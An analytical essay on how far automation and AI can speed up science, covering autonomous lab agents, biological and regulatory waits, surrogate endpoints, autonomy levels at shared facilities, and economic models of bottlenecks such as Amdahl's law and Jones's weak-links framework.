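Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Driven Autonomous Optical Experimentation via a Self-Recursive Hardware–Software Harness*, propose a system that revises its own equipment, software and protocols when results show they are inadequate. They tested it on glasses that add images to the wearer's view, with the goal of making a chosen colour look right against a coloured background. The glasses' program could show only a fixed catalogue of colours. The system's agents needed to display any colour and hold it while a spectrometer measured the light, so they added a command to do this. The command passed all 12 checks on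 the real device.

With the new command, two rounds of feedback reduced the error for one target colour from 19.8 to 1.2 on a standard scale of colour difference. In a separate test with five target colours, the median error fell from 9.4 to 1.9. The agents also revised the mathematical model that predicts how colours combine. The new model gave a closer match in seven of nine tests, which is weak evidence that it is better, because a model only as good as the old one would do at least this well about 9 percent of the time.

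Although the proposal covers hardware, the revisions in this demonstration were to software and models. The glasses could always show the extra colours, but the agents had no way to request them. Agents can remove many such software limits by writing code. If the glasses had been physically unable to produce a colour, the agents would have needed different glasses.

*JARVIS* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) goes further toward building hardware. A person asked for a filter circuit to remove the 60-hertz hum of the electricity grid from a signal. An AI agent decided how strong the filter had to be, designed the circuit board and rehearsed building it in a digital twin that the agent had made by scanning the workbench. Before the agent used any material, the rehearsals exposed five defects, including a test plan that would have rejected a correct board.

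After a person agreed to the plan, the agent had a robot arm and several desktop machines print the circuit in silver ink, place the parts, melt the solder and test the board. This took 2 hours and 39 minutes without human help. The board reduced the hum to about 1/340 of its original strength, well below the agent's target of 1/100. It also weakened some low frequencies that it should have let through. The agent identified the cause and drew an improved board, but tested it only in the twin.

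Zhou and colleagues contrast their agent, which builds a working device, with the self-building laboratory, which produces samples. Building a device is harder in one respect, because each new design needs new construction programs and a new test. But this kind of filter is a standard circuit, and Zhou and colleagues have reported only one complete run. Many instruments also need lenses, vacuum chambers or precisely machined metal, which a circuit printer cannot make.

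Neither system found a new physical principle of measurement, but neither was asked to, so this doesn't show that machines can't. Checking an instrument based on a new principle would be difficult for people and machines alike. The inventor can compare it with older instruments where both work, but the most interesting readings are often those that no older instrument can take. To check those, the inventor needs a theory that predicts some of them, or a second new instrument that works differently.

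A successful invention can also temporarily lower the share of experiments that are automated. If a new instrument attracts 30 percent of a field's work and no robot can operate it, at least 30 percent of the work is manual until a robot can. This period could be short if machines design the instrument, because they could give it software controls and write its first protocols while they build it. If people build the first version by hand, with knobs to turn and samples to align by eye, the early experiments will probably stay manual for longer.

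## Experiments that must wait for nature, equipment or permission

Even if robots could operate every instrument, many experiments would take almost as long as they do today. Cells need time to divide, and nobody can know whether a patient will survive for five years until five years have passed. Researchers also have to queue for scarce equipment and wait for committees to give permission. An incubator can run unattended, so waiting for nature does not reduce the share of work that can be automated, but it does limit how quickly results arrive.

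### How long the waits are

Growing cells usually takes days or weeks, and animals take longer. A mouse can breed about ten weeks after its parents mated, so an experiment that needs three generations of crossing cannot start for about seven months. Some mouse models of disease give a first meaningful result only after the animals have aged, as Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (2026).

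Clinical trials take nearly 7.5 years on average, according to OpenAI. Only part of that time is unavoidable. Suppose researchers want to know how many cancer patients are still in remission five years after a treatment. They spend a year on funding and approvals and two years recruiting patients, so the last result arrives eight years after they began. Even if software did the paperwork and found every patient in a day, the trial would still need five years of follow-up.

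Teslo writes in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that proving a drug slows human ageing would mean following large numbers of people for decades. Animal studies are only a partial substitute. Jacob Kimmel, who heads a longevity company, says in Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (2026) that there is no practical way to measure primate lifespans at scale. Ecologists have the same difficulty, since studying how a meadow responds to ten dry summers in a row takes ten years.

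Instrument time is scarce at large X-ray and neutron sources. James Le Houx of the ISIS neutron source in England writes in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* that visiting teams get 48 to 96 hours of beam time. Astronomers also have to share telescopes, and sometimes they have to wait for the event they want to observe. If a planet passes in front of its star once a year, observing three passes takes at least two years.

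### Amodei's five limiting factors

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a company that sells AI, is very optimistic about what millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, could achieve. But in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he also lists five factors that would limit them.

| Factor | Amodei's example | A possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace | Learn from cells what now requires live animals |
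| Need for data | Physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them | Build a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | None in the general case |
| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials | Improve the trial system |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

In a chaotic system, tiny errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If the errors double every two days, measurements that are a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. Scientists who want to know what happens beyond the forecast's range have to wait and watch.

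Amodei argues that these factors will limit AI heavily at first, but that intelligence will gradually overcome most of them, though not physical laws. He expects major discoveries in biology to come at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. His best evidence is that some discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. The delay came from a missing idea rather than a slow experiment. This example benefits from hindsight, though, and does not show how often missing ideas cause delays. Amodei also doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because experiments take time and some have to follow others.

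Other writers disagree about how tight the limits are. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) argues that human imperfections, institutions and laws will slow progress more than Amodei thinks. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that his timetable would require much faster experiments and better data. But in a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable.

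Amodei has since paid more attention to regulation. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted that AI would discover drugs faster than the approval process could handle them. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that regulators set standards now for accepting simulations and early indicators in place of some slow tests.

### Running experiments in parallel

A laboratory can grow a hundred cell cultures at once and get a hundred results in the time of one, but the first result arrives no sooner. Parallel work shortens a study only when researchers are waiting for enough rare events. Suppose a trial of a bone drug needs to record 400 fractures, and 2 percent of the participants break a bone each year. With 5,000 participants the trial takes four years, and with 20,000 it takes one. But a one-year trial cannot show whether the drug still works in the fourth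 year or has begun to cause harm by then.

Some trials also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Amodei's timetable allows about one year per drug and a few attempts in succession. Five successive attempts would take five years at that rate, but 25 years if each took five, and testing other drugs at the same time would not shorten the sequence.

Much therefore depends on whether trials can become that short. Amodei expects them to, because AI will design better drugs. Teslo objects that this confuses a drug's chance of success with the time needed to prove that it works. Late-stage trials of drugs for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, succeed about 84 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent across all diseases. Yet they typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years. The objection is strong for any outcome that appears slowly. But researchers need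 fewer patients to detect a large effect, and Teslo acknowledges that they can stop a trial early if the benefit is overwhelming, so better drugs would probably shorten some trials.

### Early indicators

Researchers can skip part of the wait if an early change in some measurement reliably predicts the final outcome. Medical researchers call such a measurement a surrogate endpoint. Bone density has worked as a surrogate endpoint in some cases and failed in others.

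A major trial of fluoride found that it increased patients' bone density but did not reduce fractures, and in the 1990s regulators lost confidence in bone density as an indicator. *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, from the American think tank IFP, explains that fluoride changed the chemistry of the bone and made it denser but more brittle.

Almost all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that break down and rebuild bone, and for these drugs bone density is a much better indicator of fracture risk. The academic project SABRE combined data from more than 150,000 participants in about 50 trials and found that larger gains in bone density went with fewer fractures. The US drug regulator then accepted the change in hip bone density over 24 months as a substitute for fractures in trials with postmenopausal women (FDA, 2025).

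The new measure that the FDA accepted reduces the size and cost of trials more than their length. IFP estimates that a trial will need 500 to 1,000 participants and cost less than $100 million, compared with at least $500 million for most fracture trials. IFP also expected trials to last less than 18 months, but the new measure takes 24 months. The FDA estimates that fracture trials take two to five years, so the new measure saves at most three years.

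SABRE took 12 years, even though the data already existed. Companies and research groups held the data separately, and the project had only about $2 million. More money and easier access could probably have saved several years.

Transformer describes a circular problem: AI could help validate new indicators, but it would have to learn from clinical trials that run at today's pace. SABRE shows that the necessary data sometimes already exist. The fluoride trial suggests a harder problem, that an indicator may fail for a treatment that works in a new way. If AI invents entirely new types of drugs, as Amodei expects, regulators will have less reason to trust the old indicators for those drugs.

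Small trials can also miss harm. Merck abandoned odanacatib, an osteoporosis drug that worked, because an analysis showed a higher risk of stroke. Its programme had enrolled more than 16,000 women. If 1 percent of untreated patients and 1.5 percent of treated ones had a stroke, two groups of 8,000 would have about 80 and 120 strokes, a clear difference. Two groups of 400 would have about four and six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

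### Better measurement and simulation

A more precise instrument can reveal a slow change sooner. Suppose a fertilizer makes tree trunks thicken by an extra 2 millimetres per year. A tape measure with an error of 4 millimetres needs about two years to show the difference, while a sensor with an error of 0.1 millimetres needs less than three weeks if growth is steady. But the sensor cannot show whether the trees will survive a drought ten years later. Some measurements destroy what they measure. Finding out what is in a cell kills it, as Transformer notes, so biologists cannot follow the contents of a single tumour cell over time.

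When instrument time is scarce, researchers can learn more from it by choosing better measurements. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* estimates that a standard scan of a material uses over 99 percent of the beam on stable regions and can miss the rare spots where the material starts to fail.

Simulation can remove the wait, but for many diseases the necessary data are missing. Biologists have no equations for the human body comparable to those meteorologists use for the atmosphere, and nobody has fully recorded how a disease such as cancer develops in a living patient. Amodei suggests a more limited use, in which data from other sources replace some of the patients who would receive the old treatment for comparison. In a trial with 1,000 people, researchers could recruit up to 500 fewer, but they would still have to follow the rest for as long as the outcome takes to appear.

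### Why some facilities want people to stay in charge

Le Houx published his scale for large shared facilities in January 2026. It grades how much of the decision-making a machine takes over.

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on its own; people run the experiment |
| 1 | Follows a fixed script, even if the sample fails |
| 2 | Adjusts itself using simple signals, for example to focus the beam |
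| 3 | Recognizes and pursues scientifically important features within set limits |
| 4 | Plans a campaign across many samples, while a person can veto major changes |
| 5 | Forms and tests hypotheses without people |

*Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* places most current systems at level 2. It recommends levels 3 and 4 for national facilities and calls level 5 an "unacceptable operational risk". A program that chooses what to investigate might drive a motor into other equipment, damage a visitor's sample or lose the beam, and the repairs could stop everyone's work. Each team also brings a different experiment and has only a few days at the facility, so it cannot use them to let a program learn by trial and error.

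Le Houx therefore proposes testing programs on a simulated instrument before they control a real one, and installing hardware that blocks dangerous movements whatever the software commands. If these safeguards work well, they will also weaken his case against level 5, because it is based on the consequences of mistakes. It does not show that machines could never run such a facility.

In some experiments, a human decision would come too late. To follow a crack that moves 1 micrometre per second, in steps of a tenth of a micrometre, a system should respond within about 10 milliseconds. Sending a single 100-megabyte image over a standard fast network takes 80 milliseconds, so the system has to use smaller, simpler signals.

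*Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation* (Helleckes, Putz and colleagues, 2026) makes a parallel case for bioprocess development, in which engineers use living cells to make products such as medicines. Most automation there is still at level 1 or 2 on a similar scale. Small tests use 1 to 250 millilitres, but production tanks can hold 200,000 litres, and cells may behave differently in them. Medicines must also meet strict rules. An unsupervised laboratory could conceivably make a virus more dangerous or produce an illegal drug.

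Helleckes and colleagues want machines to handle the routine core of the work while people plan, investigate anomalies and make decisions that affect safety. They call this balance "not a compromise but a necessity". That claim goes further than their evidence, which mainly concerns the next three to five years. Better models of large tanks could reduce the technical need for people, but regulators might still require a person to take responsibility.

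### Which waits people can shorten

Most long experiments combine a wait that nature imposes with others that people have created.

| Experiment | Set by physics or biology | Set by law, ethics, money or queues |
|---|---|---|
| Mice with several altered genes | About ten weeks per generation | Approval of animal experiments, space for the animals |
| Cancer trial with a five-year outcome | Five years of follow-up | Funding, approval, recruitment |
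| Trial of a drug against ageing | Decades, unless an early indicator works | Funding, agreement on an indicator |
| X-ray or neutron experiment | Length of the measurement | Selection of proposals, queue for a slot |

The delays in the last column can shrink a lot. Blekhman reports that a research grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award. He also describes Capable, a start-up that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Capable did this by building its own animal facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. However, studying what a drug does to a mouse over a year would still take Capable a year.

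Regulators can also move faster. They approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 within nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough. In Australia, most early clinical trials need approval only from an ethics committee, and researchers just notify the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States. Queues for instruments would shrink if governments built more, but this would be expensive.

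Even the biological part of the wait can sometimes be shortened. Biologists can now edit several genes directly in a fertilized mouse egg, which can replace generations of crossing, although each remaining generation still takes ten weeks.

### Experiments on people and in the field

Ethical limits are also a human choice, but society has good reasons to keep many of them. Researchers cannot assign teenagers at random to smoke for 20 years, however cheap the experiment. They have to compare people who chose to smoke with people who did not, which leaves more room for other explanations of any difference in their health.

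Experiments on people also need participants, whom laboratory robots cannot replace. Software can run an online survey experiment from recruitment to analysis, but a study of a diet or a teaching method depends on volunteers who eat the meals or attend the lessons, sometimes for years. If their time counts as experimental work, the share of working hours that is automated can never reach 100 percent in such studies.

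Most laboratory robots cannot do fieldwork because the evidence is outside the laboratory. Wang and colleagues point out that a rock's position and the material around it affect what scientists can conclude from it, and that drilling or moving the rock may destroy some of this information. Instruments on Mars already choose some of their own targets, partly because signals take minutes to travel to Earth and back, but they choose only among measurements their designers prepared for, and each mission requires a purpose-built machine. On Earth, ecologists can leave cameras and other sensors in a forest for years, but somebody usually has to install them, replace the ones animals damage and collect any samples the sensors cannot analyse.

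## How a small unautomated share limits the whole

An ecologist who has to visit a forest once a month to collect samples will not finish her study much sooner if software analyses each batch in a minute instead of a day. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, shows how strongly such steps limit the total speed. If a share a of the total time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

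1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Suppose a project takes 1,000 days, and machines can speed up the steps that fill 900 of them. If those steps become ten times faster, they take 90 days and the whole project takes 190, which makes it 5.3 times faster. Even if those steps took no time at all, the other 100 days would remain, so speeding them up can't make the project more than ten times faster.

| Share of the time that gets faster | Ten times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
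|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

The formula uses the share of time that is sped up, which can differ from the share of work that machines do. In Ginkgo's protein campaign, for example, instant planning by GPT-5 would have saved about one hour out of 21, or less than 5 percent, because the mixtures still had to incubate for the other 20. A jammed rack that a student could fix in five minutes may stop a laboratory for eight hours if she is asleep, and all eight hours count toward the slow share.

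### A model in which laboratories can move their money

Amdahl's law assumes the speed of the slow steps is fixed, but a laboratory that saves money on one step can spend it on another. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, includes this possibility in a model of research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In the model, a team with a fixed budget wants to progress as fast as possible toward a goal, such as a drug for a certain cancer. People can do all of the many different tasks this requires, and machines can do some of them.

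Three quantities then determine how much machines speed up progress. One is the share of tasks that machines perform. Another is how good machines are at those tasks, which includes how cheaply they do them. The third is the strength of bottlenecks, meaning how much a task that goes badly holds back the rest. Jones expresses it with a number θ in a generalized mean:

progress ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

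Here r is the output of each task. If θ is 1, this is the ordinary average, and great success at one task makes up for failure at another. The lower θ is, the more the weakest tasks count. Jones's middle value is −1, which gives the harmonic mean, the same average that Amdahl's law uses for speeds. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and the output of one rises to infinity. The ordinary average becomes infinite, but the harmonic mean only rises from 1 to 2.

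At the middle value, if machines become infinitely good at certain tasks, progress speeds up by a factor of 1/q², where q is the share of the budget that used to go to all the other tasks. About two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries pays for labour, so Jones assigns the remaining third to machines. If machines became infinitely good at only the tasks they do now, progress would speed up by a factor of 1/(2/3)², or 2.25.

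Even this overstates AI's contribution, because the machine third also includes centrifuges, telescopes, electricity and buildings. If AI does only half of the tasks in that third and the rest stay as they are, q is 5/6 and the gain is a factor of 1.44.

The gains are much larger if machines also take over work from people. The table applies Jones's formula to several cases. As in his main example, each case starts with machines doing half of all research tasks.

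| Share of human tasks that machines take over | Machines no better than now | Machines 100 times better | Infinitely good machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 59 | 225 |
| 99% | 2.2 | 188 | 22,500 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 225 | No limit |

To speed up progress greatly, machines would have to take over more tasks and also get better at them. If they took over every human task but were no better at them than today's machines are at their present ones, progress would only slightly more than double. To speed up progress tenfold, they would have to take over about half of the human tasks, however good they were. If they took over 80 percent, becoming about ten times better would be enough.

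Without robots, AI could take over only part of a medical scientist's work. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* lists 14 of the job's tasks and classes only six, such as writing papers and grant applications, as needing abstract reasoning alone. The others include preparing tissue samples and operating microscopes. If AI took over the six reasoning tasks, all 14 tasks cost the same, and every machine in the laboratory became infinitely good, Jones's formula would limit the gain to about seven times. Robots that could prepare the samples would raise this limit.

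The model also implies that better machines can make a laboratory look less automated when automation is measured by spending. If machines become 100 times better at their present tasks and take over no new ones, their share of the budget falls from 33 to 5 percent. The laboratory needs to spend very little on those tasks, so it puts the rest of its money into the work that still needs people.

### Where the factor of 225 comes from

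The 225-fold gain in Jones's example exceeds the tenfold limit that Amdahl's law gives when 90 percent of the time disappears. Part of the difference arises because the 90 percent in the example refers only to human tasks. Machines take over that share and also become infinitely good at the tasks they already did. The remaining tasks accounted for only a tenth of two thirds, or one fifteenth, of the original spending, so Amdahl's law would allow a 15-fold gain.

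The other factor of 15 comes from spending the whole budget on the part that isn't automated. Suppose a project has 15 parts, and each takes a team one month and costs $100,000. Machines then make 14 of the parts instant and free, so the project takes one month instead of 15. The laboratory still has $1.5 million, so it can hire 15 teams for the remaining part. If they can divide the work perfectly, they finish it in about two days, and the project is 15 × 15 = 225 times as fast as before.

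Adding people or equipment can speed up the remaining work if that work can be divided among them. The battery researchers at Argonne, for example, had to remove the dissolved air from about 150 chemicals by hand, and ten people could probably have done this almost ten times as fast as one. Adding people or equipment does not help when the remaining step is a five-year follow-up of patients or a decision by one committee.

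Sometimes the laboratory can spend the money on more projects instead. If the last part always takes a month, a laboratory with 15 teams can run 15 projects at once and finish 15 a month instead of one every 15 months. That is 225 times as many results, although each project still takes a month. But if every project builds on the result of the previous one, the laboratory has to run them in sequence and gets only 15 times as many results.

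Jones also assumes that prices stay the same, which makes sense for a single laboratory. If all laboratories automated the same tasks at once, they would compete for the people who can do the rest. If those people's work cost five times as much, the gain would fall from 225 times to 45 times. If science could not recruit anyone new, but all its researchers could move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks would get ten times as many people and the gain would be 150 times. Retraining everyone would take years if the remaining tasks needed rare skills.

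### How strong the bottlenecks are

These results depend heavily on θ. The gain of 225 times becomes 3,375 times if θ is −½, a value Jones also considers, but only 48 times if θ is about −2.3.

The best evidence for the middle value comes from Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), who studied how often other researchers cite the work of individuals and teams in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*. According to Jones, they estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that it was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. Suppose a scientist whose papers usually receive 90 citations works with one whose papers receive 10. Leaving aside any general benefit of teamwork, the ordinary average would predict 50 citations for their joint paper, but the harmonic mean predicts 18, much closer to the weaker partner's 10.

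This evidence covers many fields, but it comes from differences between people, not machines. Jones acknowledges this in a footnote and argues that the same analysis applies to both. That is a big assumption, because a robot that runs 100 times as many tests helps in a different way from a better co-author. Scientists may also choose less ambitious projects when they work with less successful colleagues, which would lower citations even if no task held back the others.

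Past automation provides more direct evidence. Jones writes that a regression on a large dataset would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economists do not understand the economy thousands of times better. In a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones (2026) adds that the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown about 10¹⁷-fold in five decades, while economy-wide productivity has roughly tripled. Epoch AI also notes that programming tools and laboratory equipment have automated much of research without causing explosive progress.

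The historical argument is good evidence that one excellent machine rarely transforms a field by itself, but much weaker evidence for any particular value of θ, because nobody has a reliable measure of scientific progress. New discoveries may also have become harder, in which case the machines could have prevented a large slowdown. Jones's model has a separate term for this growing difficulty, but his informal comparison with the past does not distinguish it from the effect of the machines.

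*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far researchers' work can replace computing power. If the model assumes that progress requires experiments at the scale of the largest current AI systems, the estimate is close to zero, meaning that additional thinking can replace almost no computing power. Other assumptions give different estimates, and the data cover only four companies, so a wide range of values remains possible. The paper studies AI research, where experiments run on computers, so its results may not apply to chemistry or biology.

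In some models, a slow stage does not cap the gain from speeding up the others. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them, and multiply the productivity of the four stages. If three stages become ten times as productive, science becomes 1,000 times as productive. Under Amdahl's law, with four equally long stages, the same improvement would make science about three times as productive. Their model still allows a bottleneck, because a stage with no output stops everything.

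The right model depends on what the improvement does. If better software finds a good catalyst with a sixth as many experiments, and a robot runs each experiment six times as fast, the search is 36 times as fast. The gains multiply because one reduces the number of experiments and the other reduces the time for each. But faster analysis reduces neither the number of experiments nor the hours that cells need to grow, so it can save at most the time that analysis takes, as in Amdahl's law. Most robots and data pipelines speed up only part of the work in this way, while better selection of experiments can produce gains that multiply.

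### Weak links and economic growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, study the same problem for the whole economy. (This is Charles Jones of Stanford, not Benjamin Jones.) They call tasks that hold back the others "weak links". Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, with zero meaning not at all. They use 0.3, which implies stronger bottlenecks than Benjamin Jones's middle value, which is equivalent to 0.5.

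They base this on many studies of how easily companies can replace workers with machines, and on the history of computers. The number of transistors on a chip has grown by a factor of 50 million since the 1970s. Yet the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. Computers became so cheap that the economy uses far more of them but spends a smaller share of its income on them. Strong bottlenecks would produce this pattern, just as they shrink the machines' share of the budget in Benjamin Jones's imaginary laboratory.

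Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much less the US would have grown if machines had kept improving after 1950 but never taken over another task. In their main calculation, 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared. Machines contributed mostly by spreading to new tasks, where their rapid improvement could take effect. The figure is uncertain, partly because the economists asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines were doing in each year. If bottlenecks are stronger than they assume, with an elasticity of 0.1, the loss falls to 57 percent.

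If machines became infinitely good at 95 percent of all tasks and nothing else changed, total output would rise only 3.6 times if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.3. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would rise 20 times, which is also the limit Amdahl's law gives when 95 percent of the work can be sped up.

Jones and Tonetti compare long-run futures that correspond to full automation, an endless approach to it, and a permanent ceiling below it. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which they assume is half a percent a year. If machines take over every task, growth accelerates without limit. But if automation continues at its historical pace, these paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Even if machines in every industry improve as fast as computers have, growth does not explode until almost 2060. These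 figures come from a preliminary draft of March 2026 and may change.

Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), therefore expects the large gains to come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts much of this reasoning but expects machines to take over the tasks much sooner, with economic growth reaching at least 30 percent a year by 2040. They disagree mainly about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks, and past growth rates are weak evidence about that.

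### Whether scientists will redesign the slow steps

All these calculations take the slow tasks as given. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that a bottleneck creates a strong incentive to remove it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, but a company whose robots stand idle for 100 days while one technician prepares samples will put its best engineers on sample preparation. Coey also suggests that digital workers (AI systems that a company can copy as often as it likes) could replace the slowly growing supply of human labour.

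The history of experiments supports the first point. The plate reader at Argonne, the new DNA sequencing machines and gene editing in fertilized mouse eggs each gave scientists another way to reach the goal, so nobody had to build a robot to do the old step.

Jones and Tonetti allow for such changes by treating them as new procedures for an old task. Farmers have always tilled the soil, for example, but they went from hand tools to an ox and plough and then to satellite-guided tractors. So their model includes redesign, but not the extra effort that people would direct at the worst bottleneck. Adding that effort would probably make growth faster than their calculations suggest. Coey acknowledges that it is hard to say how much faster without a model.

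Redesign also has limits. A new procedure may answer a slightly different question, as when researchers measure bone density instead of fractures. Once one slow step is gone, the next slowest sets the pace, as the supply of chemicals did at Argonne. A digital worker can replace a person who reads X-ray patterns, but it cannot observe a patient's five-year outcome after one year. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) finds that even if AI did all computer-based work better and more cheaply than people, science would still be limited by choosing what to pursue, access to physical equipment, validation and the decisions of institutions. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects mathematics and theoretical subjects to speed up first because other sciences need slower tests to validate a result. It also proposes using AI to remove some of these bottlenecks.

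A small human share limits speed permanently only if it stops shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for a share that keeps shrinking. In its model of AI research, every 1 percent improvement in technology reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. If μ is 0.5, technology that is 100 times better cuts this share to a tenth, for example from 50 to 5 percent. If each task originally took the same time, Amdahl's limit on the speedup then rises from 2 to 20. Another hundredfold improvement raises it to 200. Research can therefore eventually exceed any given speed, even though the human share never reaches zero.

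Acceleration can therefore be unlimited if the automated share keeps approaching 100 percent, but not if it levels off at 95 percent. The value of μ for laboratory experiments is unknown. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise concludes that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent runaway progress if automation advances quickly enough, but that data are lacking on which tasks will stay hard.

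### The last few percent

Each percentage point of time that machines eliminate from the 1,000-day project saves ten days, but ten days matter more when fewer are left. Going from 90 to 91 percent shortens the project from 100 days to 90, while going from 98 to 99 percent shortens it from 20 days to 10 and doubles its speed. In Jones's model with infinitely good machines, raising the automated share of human tasks from 98 to 99 percent makes progress four times as fast, because the laboratory also doubles its spending on each remaining task.

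With ordinary machines, automating the last percent of human tasks matters less. If machines are 100 times better than now, going from 99 to 100 percent raises the gain only from 188-fold to 225-fold. The tasks done by machines then take up most of the time and money, so making the machines twice as good would help more than automating the last human tasks.

The last tasks are also likely to be the most expensive to automate, since laboratories tend to start with the easy and common ones. A company will pay to automate the 99th percent of the work only if the value of doing so has risen faster than the cost. This is more likely for a step that every project needs, such as preparing samples, than for one that a few projects need once.

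Amdahl's law applies to steps that depend on one another, not to separate experiments. If nobody automates the dissection of beetle antennae, robots can still copy genes just as fast. But large projects combine many kinds of experiment. Suppose a project needs 50 experiments, drawn at random from all the experiments scientists do.

| Share of experiments that stay manual | Projects that need at least one manual experiment |
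|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% |
| 9% | 99.1% |
| 2% | 64% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 0% | 0% |

Reducing the manual share from 10 to 9 percent makes almost no additional projects fully automatic. Reducing it from 2 to 1 percent makes about another quarter of all projects fully automatic, and automating the last percent adds the remaining 39 percent.

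## Whether machines can choose the questions and judge the answers

Every project starts with a choice of question and ends with a judgment about what the answer is worth. If only people can make those decisions, no project can be fully automated. But scientists who want people to keep making them may be claiming that machines can never choose good research questions, that machines cannot do so yet, or that people should not let them. A better AI model could refute the second claim but would not affect the third, which depends on what science is for.

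### Whether anything rules it out

*Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, including King, 2024) lists four things that make a scientific task hard to automate. Most of them also hold back human scientists.

| What makes the task hard | Example | Does it limit people too? |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered or unreliable information | Choosing a question draws on colleagues' opinions, news and funding announcements | Yes, though people hear much that nobody writes down |
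| Too many possibilities to search | Finding the best experiment to test an idea | Yes |
| Complicated equipment | Recording signals from inside a brain | Less, because hands are adaptable |
| Goals that are a matter of opinion | Choosing between two scientific models | Yes, people often disagree |

Musslick and colleagues cite mathematical analyses suggesting that discovering the true theory of how the mind works may take an impossible amount of computation, even with unlimited data. If so, human scientists cannot reliably discover it either, unless brains can solve problems that no computer can. People make progress using rules of thumb and luck, and machines can use both.

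Human judgments of research quality also vary a lot. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees assess the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second round. This disagreement means there is no fixed human standard for machines to match, but it also makes them harder to train, since nobody can give them the right answers.

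Expectations can distort human judgment too. When researchers automated the collection of data on newborn chicks, the results contradicted earlier evidence that the chicks have a certain ability to learn statistical patterns.

Musslick and colleagues mention Alexander Fleming in favour of human judgment. He discovered penicillin because he looked closely at a contaminated dish instead of throwing it away. A robot programmed to discard contaminated dishes would have missed it, but one that photographs every dish and flags unusual ones might not have. The example shows that noticing accidents is valuable, but not that only people can do it. Musslick and colleagues call it an open empirical question how far the automation of science will go.

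In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026), Mario Krenn, a physicist whose programs design experiments, and Heather Champion, a philosopher, ask what conditions a machine must meet to do science independently. Their ten questions cover understanding, motivation, curiosity, surprise, interest, creativity, novelty, teaching, the rules of science and the future role of people. They want definitions that a computer can calculate and that apply to both people and machines.

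A machine programmed to seek surprising results will choose different experiments depending on how surprise is defined. Shannon's surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the machine had assigned to the result. Bayesian surprise measures how much the result changes the probabilities the machine assigns to its hypotheses. Suppose a device prints random numbers from 1 to 1,024. Each number has a surprisal of 10 bits but a Bayesian surprise of zero, because the machine's model already treats the numbers as random. If the machine instead runs a perfectly reliable test of a drug to which it assigns a 50 percent chance of working, either result has a surprisal of 1 bit and a Bayesian surprise of 1 bit. Given the choice, a machine that maximizes surprisal would therefore keep recording random numbers, while one that maximizes Bayesian surprise would test the drug.

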